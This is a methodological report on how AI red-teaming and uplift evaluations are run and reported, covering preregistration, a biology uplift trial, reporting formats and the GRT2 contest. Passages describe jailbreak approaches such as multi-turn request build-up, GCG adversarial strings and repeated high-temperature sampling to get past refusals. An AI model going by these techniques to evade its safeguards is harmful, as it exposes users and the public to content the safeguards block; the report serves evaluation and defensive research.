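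The registration set an equivalence margin of plus or minus two percentage points. The models gave safe answers 75.9% of the time when asked directly, and two of the scaffolds each lowered this by 0.8 points. Both drops were statistically significant, as tiny differences often are in a sample of 60,000. But the plausible range for each lay entirely inside the margin, so Gringras could conclude that they were too small to matter on average. The third scaffold, map-reduce, lowered the rate by 7.3 points, well outside the margin. Without a margin, he could have reported that all three scaffolds damage safety. Because he set it beforehand, readers also know that he didn't widen it to excuse a bad result.

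The questions he had registered as a test of sycophancy turned out to ask about facts, such as whether the model uses a standard component called self-attention. After some early data collection, he added a real sycophancy benchmark in an addendum to the registration and kept the old questions as a comparison unrelated to safety. Registration didn't prevent the mistake, but it let readers see it. In an unregistered study, they might have seen only the four sensible benchmarks and not known there had been a fifth.

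Gringras also compares nine elements of the plan with what he did. Four ended up as registered and five did not. For instance, he added a sixth model, changed the main statistical model and, because of a configuration error, allowed the scaffolds only half the planned output length.

His experience is the best evidence for fixing the scoring rule in advance. He had planned to have a model judge the answers on the refusal benchmark, but in an earlier version of the paper he used software that searched for typical refusal phrases. The two methods agreed poorly. When he compared them on five exploratory findings, he concluded that the phrase search would have created, reversed or overstated four, two of which he marked as reversed. In one of those two, an apparent drop of 14.2 points for the Chinese model DeepSeek V3.2 became a rise of 3.6 points under the model judge. The main map-reduce result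 is more secure, since its largest losses were on multiple-choice benchmarks.

A primary outcome can be registered in advance and still be uninformative. On the sycophancy benchmark, map-reduce changed the average score by only 0.4 points, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 lost 16.8 points and Meta's Llama 4 gained 18.8. A developer who registered the average as its primary outcome and reported it faithfully would have told customers of either model almost nothing. The plan also needs to specify the wording of the questions. In a smaller experiment, models resisted sycophancy in 33.7% of multiple-choice answers and 53.3% of open-ended answers to the same questions, although the two formats were also scored differently.

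Gringras's study shows that one researcher can preregister a large AI safety evaluation and report his departures from the plan. However, it used fixed questions, which he could list beforehand, and did not search for attacks. A red team that adapts to a model's answers can list its objectives in advance but not its prompts. Gringras notes other differences from a clinical trial, including the lack of a placebo and of human participants. He also built much of his software with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models he tested. Excluding that model from the analysis reduced the map-reduce effect to 5.6 points, but the effect remained significant.

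### A trial with a control group

Vaccaro and colleagues point out that few red-team reports cover what a motivated person could have done with a search engine. They want experiments with at least three conditions: people with ordinary tools, the AI alone, and people with the AI. Their main measure, uplift, is the success rate of people with the AI divided by the success rate of people without it. If 15% succeed with the AI and 3% without it, the uplift is five.

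If nobody succeeds without the AI and somebody does with it, the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a warning that the model has given people a new ability. In a small trial, this result could also be luck. If 2% of people could do the task unaided, there would be about a one-in-five chance that nobody in a group of 76 succeeded.

An uplift trial compares how well people do a harmful task, or a harmless stand-in for it, with and without AI help. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public uplift trial in a biology laboratory, with 153 participants who had little laboratory experience. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. They worked for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, in 39 four-hour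 sessions, on tasks that stand in for the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The materials were harmless substitutes, and the staff gave no technical help. The models came from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and ran without their safety classifiers.

Hong and colleagues registered the trial before participants started. Its primary outcome was completing all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. The participants knew which group they were in, but the staff who assessed their samples did not.

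| Result | AI and internet | Internet only | Comparison | Place in the plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | P = 0.759 | Primary outcome |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% | P = 0.059 | Secondary outcome |
| The same task, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | P = 0.025 | Supporting analysis |
| Estimated success on a typical task | – | – | 1.42 times as likely with AI (plausible range 0.74 to 2.62) | Post hoc |

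P is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large in favour of AI if AI had no effect. Hong and colleagues counted P values below 0.05 as significant. The last row of the table comes from a statistical model that combines all five tasks in the trial, including two outside the core.

An investigator free to choose the headline result could have picked the third row and reported that AI significantly helps novices grow cells. Because the plan is public, readers can see that the primary outcome showed no benefit and that the 1.42 estimate came from an analysis devised afterwards. Hong and colleagues still write in their discussion that AI access improved performance on the cell-growing task. The test on all participants narrowly missed their significance threshold, so the claim rests on other analyses, including one in which the AI group succeeded about six days sooner.

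The same row shows the value of a control group. If a red team reported only that 69% of novices could grow human cells with a chatbot's help, readers might be alarmed. That figure is much less alarming next to the 55% of the control group who managed it with search engines and videos.

Hong and colleagues changed parts of the plan. They registered the detailed analysis plan after the trial had started and replaced the original statistical test because so few people succeeded. After the last session, they cut the amount of virus participants had to produce to a fifth of the original target, because they had supplied too little DNA to reach that target. They made all these changes before they learned who was in which group, so they could not have picked them to favour either side. They report the changes with reasons, as CONSORT requires. Their flow diagram shows that 25 of the 153 participants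 left early or missed too many sessions, and the main analysis counts these people as failures.

The null result is weak evidence that AI makes no difference. Hong and colleagues expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish the core tasks. The actual rates were much lower, so the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The data are consistent with AI cutting the success rate to a quarter, multiplying it by 2.6, or anything in between. They are evidence against a fivefold uplift, which Vaccaro and colleagues give as an example of an effect worth ruling out, at least for these models and novices.

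This kind of AI safety test fits the trial model best. The study had a question that the investigators could fix in advance, a countable outcome and participants who could be assigned at random. It was also slow. Almost eight months passed between the first session and the paper, and two new models became available to the AI group during the trial. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their results as a worst-case estimate for frontier models. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest predicting the uplift of new models from their benchmark scores and using trials only for spot checks.

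For jailbreaks and prompt injections, the natural comparison is often another system. Testers can run the same attacks on an earlier model, as OpenAI did with Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, or on the same model without its filters. They learn whether a safeguard helps, but not whether an attacker gains much from getting past it.

### The invented exercise as a registered study

If the red team in the invented exercise had followed the trial model, it could have registered an entry like this one a week before the first conversation:

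| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Registration | Public registry, 2 March; first conversation on 9 March |
| System | The release candidate of a named date, with the public product's filters switched on |
| Question | How often can a member of the public make the assistant do each of 12 forbidden things? |
| Objectives | A to L, with a one-sentence description of each |
| Sample size | 200 conversations for each objective, enough for a 95% chance of at least one success if the true rate is 1.5% |
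| Primary outcome | The highest success rate on any one objective |
| Secondary outcomes | The success rate on every objective, and by approach where the team uses several |
| Rule for success | Written for each objective; two people judge the assistant's final answer, and a third settles disagreements |
| Interrupted conversations | Testers replace them and report how many there were for each objective |
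| Side effects | The share of 500 harmless requests that the assistant refuses |
| Changes | Listed in the final report with dates and reasons |

Under this plan, the main result is the 12% rate on objective A, with a plausible range of about 8% to 17%. A developer that led with the 1.25% average instead would be switching outcomes. But the protection depends on the choice of primary outcome. If the team had registered the average, 1.25% would have been the correct headline.

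The flow diagram accounts for every conversation. Suppose the testers had to start 2,460 of them to complete the planned 2,400:

```
ENROLMENT    2,460 conversations started (2,400 planned)
                              |
             +----------------+----------------+
             |                |                |
ALLOCATION   A: 204           B: 241           C to L: 2,015
             |                |                |
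FOLLOW-UP    4 interrupted    41 interrupted   15 interrupted
             |                |                |
ANALYSIS     200 judged       200 judged       2,000 judged
             24 successes     6 successes      0 successes
```

Random faults would have interrupted about five conversations on each objective, but 41 were interrupted on B. Perhaps a filter cut them off, which would be good news, or perhaps the testers abandoned conversations that were going badly for the developer. If the attacks would have succeeded in all 41, the success rate on B would be 47 in 241, or about 20%, and B would replace A as the assistant's weakest point. Readers could not have seen this possibility from the original table of results.

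The exercise still has no control group. Objective A was to make the assistant write a message that impersonates a bank. Fraudsters wrote such messages before chatbots existed, so in a trial, people with only a search engine might do nearly as well. The 12% would then measure how easily testers get past the safeguards, but would be a poor measure of how much the assistant helps a criminal.

The diagram also ends with the analysis. Investigators in a drug trial estimate the drug's effects but do not repair the drug. The CONSORT checklist has no item for repairs or retests, so the developer could follow it fully and report 24 successes on objective A without saying who will fix the filter, or by when.

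## The case for a reporting format made for AI

The case for a reporting format made for AI rests on how red-teaming differs from penetration testing and clinical trials. Penetration testers and trialists know roughly what a result will look like before they start, either a way into the system or a count of a named outcome. Many people who red-team language models, by contrast, say they search a space too large to cover and decide along the way which of the model's answers count as harmful.

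### Searching for harm while defining it

Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 people who build or reuse datasets of attack prompts. Twenty of them described red teaming as exploration. One called it a very hard search problem, because a prompt can be any combination of text and nobody can try them all. This group wanted a high attack success rate, but they also wanted varied prompts, since two that differ by a few words reveal the same weakness. The other two interviewees treated red teaming as classification and checked a model's answers against predefined categories of bad content.

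If red teaming is a search, nobody can say how well the attacks tried represent the attacks that exist. One interviewee said this about his own dataset, because new exploits keep appearing. Feffer and colleagues found a related problem in the six exercises they studied. Precise instructions steer testers towards problems the organisers already expect, while vague ones can produce results that have little to do with real use. Testers still found harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed.

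The interviewees also struggled to say what counts as harm. Two found it hard to judge whether a model infringes copyright by supplying Ed Sheeran's lyrics on request. A researcher working abroad wasn't sure how to treat prompts about smoking cannabis, because the law at home was different. Another interviewee asked whether a model that gives fictional bomb-making instructions fails by engaging with the request at all, or only if the instructions would work. Some answers begin with a refusal and then comply.

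Testers make similar decisions when they choose their prompts. One interviewee favoured prompts about illegal acts over prompts about fake celebrity news, which he thought less serious. Another deleted 100 copyright prompts from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, because the labels didn't match his understanding of copyright. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues conclude that testers define what counts as harm through such choices. Readers can't learn about these choices from the success rate alone.

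Public red-teaming events raise the same problem on a larger scale. For *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues from Data & Society and the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance interviewed 26 people and observed three such events. They ask who gets to define problematic behaviour and whose interests the exercise protects. Members of the public at these events could test only systems that companies had already built, and had no say in systems still under development. Singh and colleagues also want red teams to examine the organisation behind a model, as military and security red teams often do, because its routine decisions can cause failures. A table of findings or a participant flow diagram has no obvious place for the results of such an examination.

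These studies support a new format less firmly than they may seem to. Fifteen of the 22 interviewees were PhD students, only three came from industry, and 19 worked on single prompts rather than conversations, so their accounts may not represent corporate red teams well. "Exploration" is also partly a technical term from reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, and people who use it that way are willing to report a success rate. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues recommend narrowing the open search by choosing a community of users, a setting and a type of conversation, and by defining harms with experts in the field. Penetration testers would call this agreeing on a scope.

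The stronger argument for a separate format is that people disagree about which AI outputs are harmful. A report on a chatbot's answers about cannabis needs a row for who decided which answers were harmful. Penetration-test reports have no such row because nobody disputes that stealing passwords is bad.

### Who tested, and on whose terms

Feffer and colleagues wrote their question bank for red teams to use before, during and after an exercise. Before testing, the team states which version of the model it will attack, its safeguards and its stage of development. The team names the weakness it is looking for, explains why it chose that one over others, and says how much risk it would accept. It also sets criteria for a successful exercise and considers its own blind spots and incentives. During the exercise, the questions cover instructions, tools, access to the model, and whether the testers'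 time and computing power match a real attacker's. Afterwards, the team records what the exercise cost, who may read the report, what remedies it proposes, who will carry them out and how to check that they work.

The questions on versions, attackers and remedies resemble those in penetration-test documents, and setting the criteria for success in advance resembles naming a primary outcome in a clinical trial. Neither field's reports have a close counterpart to the question about a team's blind spots. Feffer and colleagues would accept four items as a minimum: the resources used, success against goals set earlier, the remedies that followed, and any other evaluations of the same model. They call the question bank unfinished and leave its evaluation to later work, so there is no evidence yet on how well it works. The bank is a guide to planning as much as to publication, so a team could also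 answer every question and keep the answers private.

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting format that concentrates on the evaluators. On the cards, auditors state who they are, what they evaluated and how, what access and resources they had, who chose and paid them, and who reviewed their work. Throughout, they justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations. They also say what would make the results obsolete, such as further training of the model, and whether they will repeat the evaluation. The items come from 25 earlier papers, supplemented by interviews with ten experts. *Audit Cards* compares the part on payment and selection to conflict-of-interest disclosure in academic research, which medical journals also expect.

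They tried the cards on 20 evaluation reports published between 2023 and 2025 by AI developers and outside testers, scoring each part from 0 to 2. The average was 0.86. Reports did best on limitations (1.30) and what the auditors had evaluated (1.25), badly on access and resources (0.35), and worst on selection and payment (0.15), where 17 of the 20 scored zero. The scores measure only disclosure, so auditors who say that nobody reviewed their work, and explain why, get full marks for review. Scores can vary widely even within one developer, as four Google DeepMind documents ranged from 0.56 to 1.44.

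Audit Cards are less useful for recording the attacks themselves. Staufer and colleagues refer auditors to existing guidance on methods for the type of evaluation they are running. Such guidance exists for benchmarks, but there was no settled guidance for red teaming.

ISED, Canada's department for innovation and industry, gives a shorter list in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post in a series by members of an international network of government AI institutes. Its five minimum items are the purpose of the evaluation, the method, the exact system and its settings, the limits of the results, and any conflicts of interest. ISED wants evaluators to make clear whether a result represents a single try or a user asking the same thing in hundreds of ways, as someone attempting a jailbreak would, and to say how far people checked the work of an automated judge.

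ISED's example shows how easily readers can overinterpret a score. A model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89%, so a rival that gets 87 may be no better. ISED does not report testing its list. It accepts that evaluators should share attack methods with developers and governments but not with the public.

### Measurements and the people who grade them

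*STREAM (ChemBio)* is much more detailed, with 28 criteria for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. The criteria cover the threat, how the test was built and graded, the effort to draw out the model's abilities, the results, the comparison with human performance, and the interpretation. The team that wrote them came from research organisations including METR, SecureBio and GovAI.

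Each criterion has a minimum level, worth half a point, and a full-credit level, worth one. The team considers a report sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it earns full credit on all 28. The information must appear in the report itself. A developer that uses a published benchmark but leaves out the human scores from the original paper loses the marks for them. Developers may omit dangerous details if they show them to an independent body that vouches for them in the report.

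Several criteria address readers' complaints about red-team reports. The developer must say which safeguards were active and whether the testers tried to get past them. For full credit, it must also describe how hard they tried, for instance in hours. In the team's invented example of a good answer, an internal red team spends 240 person-hours over six weeks preparing its techniques. If a model grades the answers, the developer names that model and says whether anyone compared its grades with those of humans or another automated grader. If people grade them, the developer reports how often the graders agreed. The team also expects the highest score to be informative alongside the average, because one dangerous answer can matter more than many harmless ones.

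The STREAM team tested its draft more than the other groups tested theirs. It took comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Five people then used a nearly final version to score two recent model reports, and the team reworded criteria in response. This tested whether readers could apply the criteria consistently, but it doesn't show that developers will report the information needed to meet them.

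The threat model comes from security, but most of the rest comes from experimental science. The team names CONSORT and preregistration as precedents, and cites the drug company Merck as a warning because it obscured worrying heart data on its drug Vioxx for years. For uplift trials, the team refers researchers to SPIRIT and CONSORT. None of the 28 criteria covers retesting after a repair.

The STREAM team gives evaluators a form to fill in, while Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, try to spare them that work. They reviewed 52 papers, interviewed 12 technical and policy specialists, and drew up a framework that covers an evaluation from its design to its later maintenance. They then built software that collects published results and fills in the cards automatically. The cards have no compulsory fields.

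An automated analysis of 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and more than 100,000 results found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and scoring rule lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce the result. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result, so readers can't check it against anyone else's. Some of the missing settings may have been lost when others collected the data, so the 96.5% figure may overstate how often developers left settings out.

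Ghosh and colleagues designed the cards around benchmarks, but the way they link scores would also suit red teams. A reader can follow every score from the headline figure down to the part of the test it came from and the rule that produced it. In the invented exercise, a reader could trace the 1.25% average to the 12% for objective A. This method comes from neither medicine nor penetration testing, although the framework does include preregistration among its items.

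### What would have changed the conclusion

One STREAM criterion requires a developer that concludes its model is safe to say what evidence would have falsified that conclusion. This addresses a problem common to all safety claims, which is that the developer may have been ready to call its model safe whatever the tests showed.

To meet the minimum level, a report must name results that could have significantly changed its conclusion. If it argues that a model is below a danger threshold because the model failed some easy tests, it must say which combination of results would have put the model above the threshold. For full credit, it must also state whether this interpretation was registered before testing, either in public or with a credible third party. The aim is to stop developers from changing their criteria after seeing the results because of commercial pressure.

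In the team's invented example, a developer sends five conditions to the British and American AI institutes before testing, and agrees to raise the model's risk level if at least three are met:

- The model beats the average human expert on two or more benchmarks.
- Novices with the model do at least 30 percentage points better than novices without it.
- The red team gets past the safeguards at least 40% of the time.
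- Internal tests find a major increase in the threat in at least four scenarios.
- More than half of an expert panel wants stricter safeguards.

Under this rule, the risk level would not rise just because a red team got past the safeguards every time. Readers may find that too lenient, but they can at least criticise the rule because it is stated.

Suppose the developer in the invented exercise concluded that its assistant was ready for release, with a 12% success rate on objective A. That conclusion could receive three different grades.

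| Statement in the report | Grade |
|---|---|
| "Red teaming showed that the assistant is ready for release." | None |
| "A success rate above 15% on any objective would have changed our conclusion." | Partial |
| The same sentence, followed by "We sent this limit to a national AI institute a week before testing." | Full |

After reading the second statement, a sceptic would suspect that the developer chose 15% because it had already seen the 12%. The third statement removes that suspicion. However, the criterion requires the developer to say *whether* it registered the interpretation, and the team's template allows for "was not", so a developer that admitted choosing 15% after seeing the result could apparently earn full credit too. This is consistent with the team's aim of grading reporting and not the quality of the evaluation, but anyone who looks only at the score will miss the admission.

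The team limited the first version to benchmarks because they are common in model reports, while red teaming and uplift trials use different methods that raise further questions about reporting. The team also had limited time and wanted the standard to stay easy to use. It chose chemical and biological weapons because experts seem to agree more about danger thresholds there than in most other areas. It expects many of the criteria to matter for red teaming too, but warns that they aren't sufficient and that some may need changing. The criterion on the number of test items is an obvious candidate for change, since a tester who improvises has no list of items to count.

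The falsification criterion would transfer more easily. When Anthropic judged Claude Opus 5.5 to be below its threshold for chemical and biological weapons, it relied partly on experts who found that the model had few original ideas. To meet the criterion, the company would have to state what expert findings would have led it to the opposite conclusion.

### The formats and the seven gaps

The table shows which of the seven gaps in current red-team reports each of the five formats would address. "Yes" means that a developer following the format would be required or advised to supply most of the missing information.

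| Gap | Question bank | Audit Cards | STREAM | Evaluation Cards | ISED's list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope and threat model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly: goals and context | Partly: purpose and context |
| 2. Version and configuration | Yes | Partly: access, with or without safeguards | Yes | Partly: settings | Yes |
| 3. Attempts and hours | Partly: time and cost | Partly: time and cost | Yes, for benchmarks | Partly: logs of test runs | Partly: one try or many |
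| 4. Rule for judging success | Partly: success of the whole exercise | Partly: meaning of the scores | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 5. Unreported results | Partly: reasons for withholding details | No | Partly: results under other test conditions | Partly: preregistration, kept elsewhere | No |
| 6. Severity | Partly: acceptable risk | No | Partly: risk level of the model | No | No |
| 7. Fate of each finding | Partly: remedies, with someone responsible | No | Partly: safeguards for the model as a whole | No | No |

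The formats are strongest on gaps 1, 2 and 4 (what the testers attacked, in which configuration, and how they judged success). They are weakest on severity and on what happened to each finding, the two gaps that a penetration-test report fills best, partly because STREAM and Evaluation Cards started from benchmarks, which produce scores rather than a list of things to repair. Flaw reports, in which a person documents one failure of an AI system with evidence, come closer to the actionable reports that Ji and Shea-Blymyer's interviewees wanted.

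No format fills gap 5. Ghosh and colleagues leave it to separate registries to record decisions made before a test, because their software can collect only published information.

The formats do add information that has no number in the table, mainly about the people who decided what counts as harm. Suppose that objective B in the invented exercise was to make the assistant help someone buy a prescription medicine without a prescription. A report that drew on all the formats might include these entries:

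| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| Who chose the 12 objectives? | The four testers, all software engineers; a pharmacist advised on B |
| What did they drop? | Three objectives, including one on song lyrics, because they couldn't agree what would count as a success |
| Whose rules apply to B? | The law of the country where the assistant first goes on sale |
| How did the search develop? | In trial conversations before the main test, one tester found that requests built up over several turns worked better, and the team adopted this as one of its four approaches |
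| Where did the judges disagree? | On B, both judges saw a success in four conversations and they split on ten; the third judge counted two of the ten |
| Who pays the testers? | The developer employs all four |
| When do the results expire? | After any further training or any change to the filter |

The entry on the judges shows how much objective B's success rate depends on the scoring rule. The published rate is 3%, or six successes in 200. For the same conversations, the rate would have been 2% if the team had counted only those that both judges considered successes, and 7% if it had counted every one that either judge did.

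### Too many formats, and none compulsory

One objection to a new format is that AI developers already have many, and past ones have not been widely adopted. Ghosh and colleagues compare their cards with 15 earlier formats and tools, including Audit Cards, STREAM and a separate proposal called EvalCards. They say that most reporting formats remain proposals on paper. Evaluators who fill in several forms also have to enter the same facts repeatedly.

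All five formats in the table are voluntary, so a developer can choose the most lenient one or none. Governments have done little to settle which format developers should use. Staufer and colleagues examined 21 laws, company policies and other AI governance frameworks and found that most lacked guidance on rigorous reporting.

Staufer and colleagues say that developers can add the information the new formats call for to the system cards they already publish. When the STREAM team wrote its own examples, it found that a few sentences were enough for many criteria, and it hopes that a ready-made template will save safety teams time. It also expects to revise the standard and invites regulators to use it. ISED points to a reporting template from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and expects such templates to become more common. But it wants them to stay flexible, because rigid rules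 could encourage developers to game them. More flexible templates, however, make reports harder to compare.

Formats made for AI are voluntary, but so are PTES and the NIST guide for most organisations. A legislature could make any of these formats compulsory, as the EU did with threat-led tests. The older conventions have the advantage that their users have already settled on them, so a lawmaker wouldn't have to choose among 16 candidates first.

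Automation could reduce the paperwork of reporting, but it would help red teams less than benchmark designers. Software can copy a benchmark score and its settings from a public leaderboard. A red team's failed attacks, abandoned objectives and split verdicts are usually in the developer's private files, where Ghosh and colleagues' software can't collect them.

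## Whether one successful attack is a finding or only a rate counts

A penetration tester who logs in to a server with a default password has proved that the server is vulnerable, and the client can repeat the login and get the same result. A language model's output is partly random, so the model may refuse a request nine times and comply on the tenth, and its developer may already know this. If the system card lists a 95% refusal rate for hateful requests, a tester who reports one hateful answer has given the developer no new information.

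Penetration testing and clinical trials give AI red teams conflicting models. Penetration testers treat one working attack as a finding, while trialists wouldn't draw a conclusion from one patient and would ask how many attempts failed. Some failures fit neither approach. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) cites two incidents in which lawyers submitted court briefs containing case law that chatbots had made up. Nobody had attacked the chatbots, but the false citations harmed the lawyers, their clients and the courts. McGregor and colleagues ask whether such harm is the expected result of a known failure rate or a sign of a deeper problem that the developer should investigate and disclose.

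### Generative Red Team 2

McGregor and colleagues tested one answer in August 2024 at Generative Red Team 2 (GRT2), a contest that the group AI Village hosted at the DEF CON hacker conference. Participants in the previous year's event had looked for single examples of a model behaving badly, according to AI Village's *Announcing Generative Red Team 2 at DEF CON 32*. In 2024 the organisers instead wanted flaw reports, with evidence that the model broke its stated policy or intended behaviour.

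The target was OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, together with WildGuard, a model that screens requests and answers for harm. Over two days, 495 participants wrote 200 flaw reports and earned $7,400 of a $10,000 prize pool. Staff from the Allen Institute and UL Research Institutes acted as a company deciding whether a report justified changing its product or documentation.

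Participants had to show that OLMo didn't live up to its model card, a short document about what the model should and shouldn't do. According to CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*, one of the card's claims was that the model would refuse at least 95% of toxic questions about members of minority groups. Over 20 such questions, a model that refuses exactly 95% would give one bad answer on average, and four or more less than 2% of the time. Four bad answers would therefore be real evidence against the claim.

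The panel graded reports on three criteria, which AI Village's *Rubric* sets out:

| Criterion | Question | Grade to aim for |
|---|---|---|
| Significance | Does the behaviour violate the model card? | Violation |
| Consistency | Do published tests already cover this behaviour? | Unknown, because they don't |
| Evidence | Did the participant build the data soundly, and does it support the argument? | Adequate and sound |

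The panel sent most reports back at the first stage of review, usually because the participant had shown one instance of a known kind of failure rather than a systematic flaw. AI Village's *Day 1 GRT2 Judging Recap and Notes* explains that if a system behaves properly 99% of the time, a tester needs about 100 guesses on average to find a failure. Finding one therefore shows only that the failure rate is above zero, which the developer never denied.

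Many participants came from security and found this frustrating. After half a day of judging, the organisers raised the bounty for a full report tenfold, to $500, and added a $50 tier for a single prompt that made OLMo violate its model card. They regraded the earlier reports and paid more than 20 of the small bounties, mostly for jailbreaks. Participants could mass-produce jailbreaks and collect $50 for each, so by the end of the first day the panel had excluded jailbreaks from the lower tier. Anyone with a jailbreak then had to show a general failure and compete for the $500 bounty.

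The small bounties were still useful. One security engineer began by submitting single jailbreaks, was annoyed when the panel rejected them, and later built systematic demonstrations. He won two $500 bounties and a $1,000 bonus for the best body of work, and earned $2,350 in total. McGregor and colleagues believe he would have given up without the early $50 payments. They advise companies to seek systematic flaws but also to reward single examples, up to a limit.

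Colin Shea-Blymyer of CSET won the prize for the best single report without using a jailbreak. He asked OLMo for help with laws that don't exist, such as a Nevada bill on "AI sanitation", and the model summarised them. He submitted eight prompts with success statistics for each. The judges wanted 20, so he wrote 12 more. The organisers then added a warning about professional advice to the model card. Like a penetration test, his report named a weakness that the owner could act on, and like a clinical trial, it supported the finding with repeated trials.

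The event's software logged every prompt and answer, so participants couldn't submit the failures and hide the many times OLMo had behaved well. When the panel checked some reports against the log, it found arguments that didn't match the data. AI Village has since published the requests as a dataset. Participants could still have rehearsed on a private copy, because anyone can download OLMo, but the log made it much harder to present a rare failure as a common one.

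The contest also showed that a rate can easily depend on the configuration. While processing reports, the panel discovered that WildGuard's setting was more permissive than they expected. When WildGuard detected harm, it prompted OLMo to answer again with a refusal, whereas a stricter setting would have guaranteed one. The permissive setting made jailbreaks easier, and the participants didn't know about it.

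GRT2 was a single event with unusual participants, and its judges included people responsible for OLMo's safety. A company could use their standard to dismiss embarrassing attacks as isolated. The standard suits false legal advice, where the harm grows with the number of bad answers, but it is poorly suited to working instructions for a weapon, which a person can save after getting them once.

### One try or many

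An attacker who fails can usually try again. If each try succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. On objective A of the invented exercise, the testers succeeded in 12% of conversations. At that rate, an attacker with ten independent tries would have about a 72% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.88¹⁰).

| Success rate per try | Within 10 tries | Within 100 tries |
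|---|---|---|
| 12% (objective A) | 72% | Over 99.9% |
| 3% (objective B) | 26% | 95% |
| 1.5% | 14% | 78% |
| 0.07% (Anthropic's figure for Fable 5.1) | 0.7% | 7% |

The third row matters for objectives C to L, on which the testers never succeeded. If the true rate on objective C were 1.5%, there would be about a 5% chance that all 200 attacks failed. By the usual 95% standard, the test therefore rules out rates above about 1.5% but nothing lower. Even though no attack on C succeeded in the test, three out of four attackers could succeed if each tried 100 times. Pooling the ten objectives, with 2,000 failed attacks, lowers the limit on their average rate to 0.15%. But the average would also be 0.15% if nine objectives had a true rate of zero and the tenth had a rate of 1.5%.

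All these figures assume that the tries are independent, but one tester's tries rarely are, because people return to ideas that worked and reuse wording. On objective A, requests built up over several turns worked 40% of the time, compared with 6%, 2% and 0% for the other three approaches. If those rates are right, the chance of success within ten tries depends on how the attacker chooses among the four approaches.

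| Attacker's habit | Chance of success within 10 tries |
|---|---|
| Chooses an approach at random for every try | 72% |
| Chooses one approach at random and keeps to it | 41% |
| Always builds the request up over several turns | 99% |
| Always asks directly | 0% |

The first two attackers have the same 12% chance on their first try. The second does much worse over ten tries because a person who picks a bad approach keeps failing for the same reason. A real attacker may do better than any of the four by learning from each refusal and from other people's successes. NIST analysed a red-teaming competition and found families of "universal" attacks that often worked across different scenarios and models. Attacks that beat the more robust models were especially likely to work on weaker ones. Once someone publishes such an attack, thousands of people can use it without repeating the failed tries.

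A test is also less informative than its size suggests when its attempts are not independent. The plausible range of 8% to 17% for objective A was calculated as if the 200 conversations were independent. If one tester's wording produced most of the successes, another team might easily get a rate outside that range. Likewise, 200 failed attempts that slightly vary one idea are closer to one test than to 200. A report should therefore count distinct approaches as well as attempts.

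### When two success rates are comparable

Companies and researchers often use attack success rates to rank models or attack methods. In *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, mostly at Microsoft Research, argue that the evidence doesn't support many of these rankings. They say red-team studies often make the same kind of mistake as a drug trial that compared the share of patients alive after two years on a new treatment with the share alive after three years on the old one.

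A comparison of two attack success rates should meet two conditions. Conceptual coherence requires that the quantities behind the rates be worth comparing, such as three-year survival in two groups of patients. Measurement validity requires that each rate accurately measure its quantity. Larger samples reduce random error but don't help meet either condition, because a precise estimate of two-year survival is still not an estimate of three-year survival.

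One of their examples is a published comparison of two jailbreaking methods on Meta's Llama 2. The newer method had a success rate of 89%, against 31% for an established one called GCG, which adds a computer-generated string of text to a harmful request. For each request, the newer method collected 392 answers, eight in each of 49 settings, and used software to select the most promising one. GCG improved its string over 500 steps but then collected only one answer. If a request has just a 1% chance of working each time, the chance of at least one success in 392 tries is 98%.

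Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment on two Llama 2 models with the same 100 requests, this time taking 49 answers in each setting. The success rate for a single try stayed near 20% in most settings and changed only at the highest temperatures, where the model picks its words most randomly. The chance of at least one success in 49 tries rose steadily with temperature. More randomness made many requests less likely to succeed but gave a small chance to others that had almost never worked. A request with a 2% chance per try works at least once in 49 tries about 63% of the time.

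They then sent a set of harmful requests to a Llama 2 model without a jailbreak, 50 times each at a high temperature, and 83% of the requests worked at least once. In an earlier study of the same model, the best of 17 jailbreak methods had a success rate of 88%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that much of a jailbreak's apparent power can come from repetition. A red team that allows 50 tries per objective should therefore report how often a plain request would have worked at least once in 50 tries.

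The choice of requests can also ruin a comparison. The earlier study's set of 160 "harmful" requests included one for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that, of the ten requests on political activities, complying with only one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, while seven were borderline and two were harmless. A model that answered all ten would look unsafe on this measure, even though it might have broken the policy only once.

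In Anthropic's test of Fable 5.1, the attack success rate depends heavily on whether attempts or test cases are counted. The 0.07% is the rate per attempt. The two successes came in different test cases, so attackers with 200 attempts per case succeeded in two of 14 cases, or 14%. Two companies with identical results could look very different if one published only the per-attempt rate and the other only the per-case rate.

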